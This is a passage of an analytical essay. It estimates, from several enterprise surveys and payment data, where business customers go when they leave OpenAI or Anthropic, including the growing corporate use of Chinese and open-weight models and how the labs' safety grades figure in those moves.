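The companies in a16z's survey planned to increase their average spending on models from about $7 million to $11.6 million in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, they expected OpenAI's share of that spending to fall from 56% to 53%. Even with a smaller share, OpenAI would collect about $6.1 million from the average company, up 57% from $3.9 million.

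### Six points lost, 43 gained

Enterprise Technology Research, a firm that surveys corporate technology buyers, asked about 500 respondents which models their companies used and planned to keep using. SaaStr (2026), a site about the software business, passed on the results from The Wall Street Journal. In percent of companies, they were:

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62 | 56 | -6 |
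| Claude | 21 | 48 | +27 |
| Gemini | 27 | 40 | +13 |
| Grok | 4 | 7 | +3 |

OpenAI's first figure follows from SaaStr's statement that OpenAI had led Anthropic by 41 points a year earlier. OpenAI was also at 62% in September 2025, its peak, so the decline came in the following six months. With samples of 500, chance could produce a difference of six points.

Most of the growth of OpenAI's three rivals came from companies adding suppliers. The three gained 43 percentage points between them, and companies that dropped OpenAI would account for only about a seventh of that, even if each had switched to one of the three. The percentages for the four labs add up to 114 in the first column and 151 in the second, so the average company went from using 1.1 of them to 1.5.

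Enterprise Technology Research credited much of Claude's rise to coding assistants. Anger over OpenAI's Pentagon contract might have affected the March survey results, but its effect can't be separated from that of the five earlier months of competition.

### How much could have gone to careless rivals?

The argument about careless rivals depends on the diversion ratio, the fraction of a lab's lost customers that goes to a particular rival. Enterprise Technology Research's figures barely narrow it down. Claude and Gemini each gained more than six points, so either could have taken anywhere from none to all of the companies that OpenAI lost. Grok gained three points, so it could have taken at most half of them, if OpenAI lost six points' worth of companies and Grok lost none.

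Those limits are wide because totals don't show which companies switched. For example, among 100 companies, OpenAI might fall from 60 customers to 56 over a year while Anthropic rises from 20 to 30 and xAI from four to eight. Perhaps four companies left OpenAI for xAI, and ten others added Anthropic while keeping their existing suppliers. Or perhaps the four left for Anthropic, six others added it, and four that stayed with OpenAI added xAI. The totals are the same in both cases, but the diversion ratio from OpenAI to xAI is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

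An extra assumption can narrow the range. Economists who lack better data often assume that departing customers choose among the remaining suppliers in proportion to their market shares. In late 2025, Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 27% of business spending and its rivals had 73%, including 40% for Anthropic. Anthropic would therefore receive 40/73, or 55%, of what OpenAI lost. The table compares this result with two other estimates. One uses the shares that a16z's respondents expected for 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. The other divides OpenAI's losses according to how much each rival gained in Enterprise Technology Research's survey.

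| OpenAI's leavers divide in proportion to | To Anthropic (%) | To Google (%) | To everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo's spending shares, late 2025 | 55 | 29 | 16 |
| Shares a16z's respondents expected in 2026 | 38 | 38 | 23 |
| Gains in Enterprise Technology Research's survey | 63 | 30 | 7 (Grok only) |

On these assumptions, between 77% and 93% of the business OpenAI loses goes to Anthropic or Google, and 7% to 23% goes to "everyone else". That group includes xAI, Meta, Mistral, the Chinese developers and Cohere, which the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade. Chinese models had 1% of usage in Menlo's survey, which would give them about 1.4% of OpenAI's losses. Their share has grown since, so that figure is probably too low for late 2026.

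Ramp reported that OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April 2026, its worst fall of the spring. In the first half of the year, xAI gained roughly 0.2 points a month, and so did the platforms that give companies access to many models, including Chinese ones. If both also had to replace 4% of their customers each month, a rough estimate is that together they signed up about 0.6% of all businesses in April. Even if all those firms had come from OpenAI, they would account for only a fifth of its losses.

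That ceiling assumes steady growth and leaves out firms that dropped OpenAI and moved the work to Grok or a Chinese model they were already paying for. The 2.9 points are also uncertain, because Ramp's change of method in June raised its measure of OpenAI's April rate by about seven points. Still, a fifth is consistent with the table.

All these estimates describe customers who leave for any reason. No survey of businesses shows how the ratio differs for those who leave over safety.

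Testing the claim about careless rivals would require following the same companies over time and comparing what each paid every supplier before and after a scandal, as YipitData did for ChatGPT's subscribers in the spring. Ramp's economists could use its payment records to identify businesses that stopped or sharply cut their payments to OpenAI in March and April 2026, then see which suppliers those businesses paid more over the next three months. They could do the same for a quiet month to see how departing customers normally behave. If a larger share than usual had gone to xAI after the scandal, that would support the claim.

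Researchers using payment records would also have to ask firms why they left, because the records don't show motives. Competition authorities sometimes ask customers what they would have bought if their usual product hadn't been available, and the same question would work here. Payment records also can't show when a company replaces a paid model with one it downloaded for free.

### Chinese and open-weight models

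By June 2026, very few businesses had replaced both OpenAI and Anthropic with a platform that offers hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In July, Ramp found that the share of AI-buying businesses using such platforms had risen from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June. Of those users, 85.8% also paid OpenAI and 93.2% paid Anthropic. Only 3.6% paid neither, or about 0.2% of all AI-buying businesses.

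These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying firm and 21% more than in May, so they weren't economizing overall. Ramp suggested that cheap models let them do more with AI. It also thought that counting the platforms' users overstated the use of open models, because the platforms sell access to closed ones too.

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July, Chinese models were processing a record 58% of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks. American models' share of all traffic on the platform had fallen from about 70% to 30% in a year.

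Both sets of figures can be right. People who use OpenRouter have looked for alternatives, while a company that only wants Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Counting tokens also overstates cheap models' share of spending. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as the others, their 58% of tokens would be only 12% of spending.

But payment data can also miss a lot of AI use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had never paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Yet customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen, running on servers in the United States, help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash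 had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run.

Some companies may use a Chinese model without knowing it. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The committees concluded that companies were adopting Chinese models for their price, customization and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. Both chairmen want Washington to restrict Chinese models and support American ones, so they had a reason to make the trend look large, but less reason to misstate why companies follow it. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) had listed much the same reasons in July, before the committees finished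 their work.

Technology managers give similar reasons. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear said he was drawn to open-weight models by lower costs, faster responses and protection from a lab that might launch a competing product. That last reason shows some distrust of the labs, but over competition rather than safety. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said open-weight models were among his clients' top three topics, though he didn't yet see companies using them at scale.

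The timing of shifts between open and closed models fits price and quality better than safety criticism. Menlo found that open models' share of business use fell from 19% in late 2024 to 13% in mid-2025 and 11% in November 2025. OpenAI faced safety resignations, lawsuits and a fight over its restructuring in those years, but companies, if anything, moved towards closed models. Menlo attributed the decline partly to open models being nine to 12 months behind in performance. One buyer who had tried Llama and DeepSeek found that they "couldn't keep up". Use of open models grew after Chinese models got closer to the frontier, and by then the American labs' prices were a common complaint.

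Airbnb, for example, was already relying heavily on Qwen in 2025, as Tully and colleagues noted that December, before the ChatGPT boycott, Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

This is hard to reconcile with surveys in which managers rank security near the top and cost near the bottom. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". A less cynical explanation may be that many buyers take security to mean not having to send their customers' data to anyone, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to. Kulp found that open-weight models were more popular in highly regulated industries. A hospital's lawyers can therefore consider a model the secure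 choice even if its developer, like Alibaba, has a D- from the Future of Life Institute.

Careless developers also benefit less from companies using these models than the adoption figures suggest. Alibaba earned nothing, at least directly, from Airbnb's use of its model. The House committees warn that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of computing power, but anyone could already do that to Alibaba's model before Airbnb downloaded it. Developers may earn money from business users later, since some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

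### When the criticized lab is Anthropic

A customer who leaves OpenAI can move to a lab with a better safety grade. A customer who leaves Anthropic can't, because Anthropic ranks first. The same assumption about market shares gives some idea of how much this matters:

| Anthropic's leavers divide in proportion to | To OpenAI (%) | To Google (%) | To everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo's spending shares, late 2025 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
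| Shares a16z's respondents expected in 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 |

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count as careful labs, it hardly matters whether critics attack Anthropic or OpenAI. Less careful labs would get 13% to 20% of the business Anthropic lost and 16% to 23% of the business OpenAI lost, based on the same two sets of shares. But awestover, who wanted people to go easier on Anthropic, ranks OpenAI well below both Anthropic and DeepMind. On that view, 65% to 78% of the business Anthropic lost would go to less careful labs.

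The scores in the *AI Safety Index* make it possible to compare these moves without drawing a line between safer and less safe labs. If "everyone else" is scored at 0.75, the average of the six lowest-ranked developers, the business that OpenAI lost would go from a lab scoring 2.28 to labs averaging between 1.96 and 2.16. The business that Anthropic lost would go from 2.66 to between 1.88 and 2.02, a drop at least twice as large. These scores are averages of experts' letter grades, so they are imprecise, but Anthropic's defenders are right that the average drop in score is larger for customers leaving Anthropic than for those leaving OpenAI.

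Most customers who left Anthropic would probably move to OpenAI, which most of Anthropic's customers in Ramp's sample already pay. About 7% of Anthropic's customers used a platform with Chinese models in June, as did nearly the same share of OpenAI's. But those firms spend heavily, so each one matters more than a typical customer.

Programmers are the most likely exception. Claude is strongest in coding, where Wang and colleagues found that Gemini was weak, so OpenAI is the only lab with a similar grade that offers a close substitute. Cursor is another obvious option, but xAI now owns it, and Cursor built its own model, Composer, from a Chinese one. A programmer who switched from Claude to Composer would therefore be relying on two developers outside the top three.

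It is harder to predict what customers will do if they lose faith in Anthropic over safety than if they lose faith in OpenAI, because no rival looks safer than Anthropic. If many stayed because they had no better option, Anthropic would lose fewer customers than OpenAI would from the same criticism.

The number of customers who leave matters as much as where they go. If criticism drove away 2% of Anthropic's business customers, which is more than any of the evidence shows, about 760 firms in Ramp's sample would leave. Of these, 100 to 150 would go to developers ranked below Google DeepMind, or 500 to 600 using awestover's line instead. For comparison, xAI gained about 1,900 firms in October alone.
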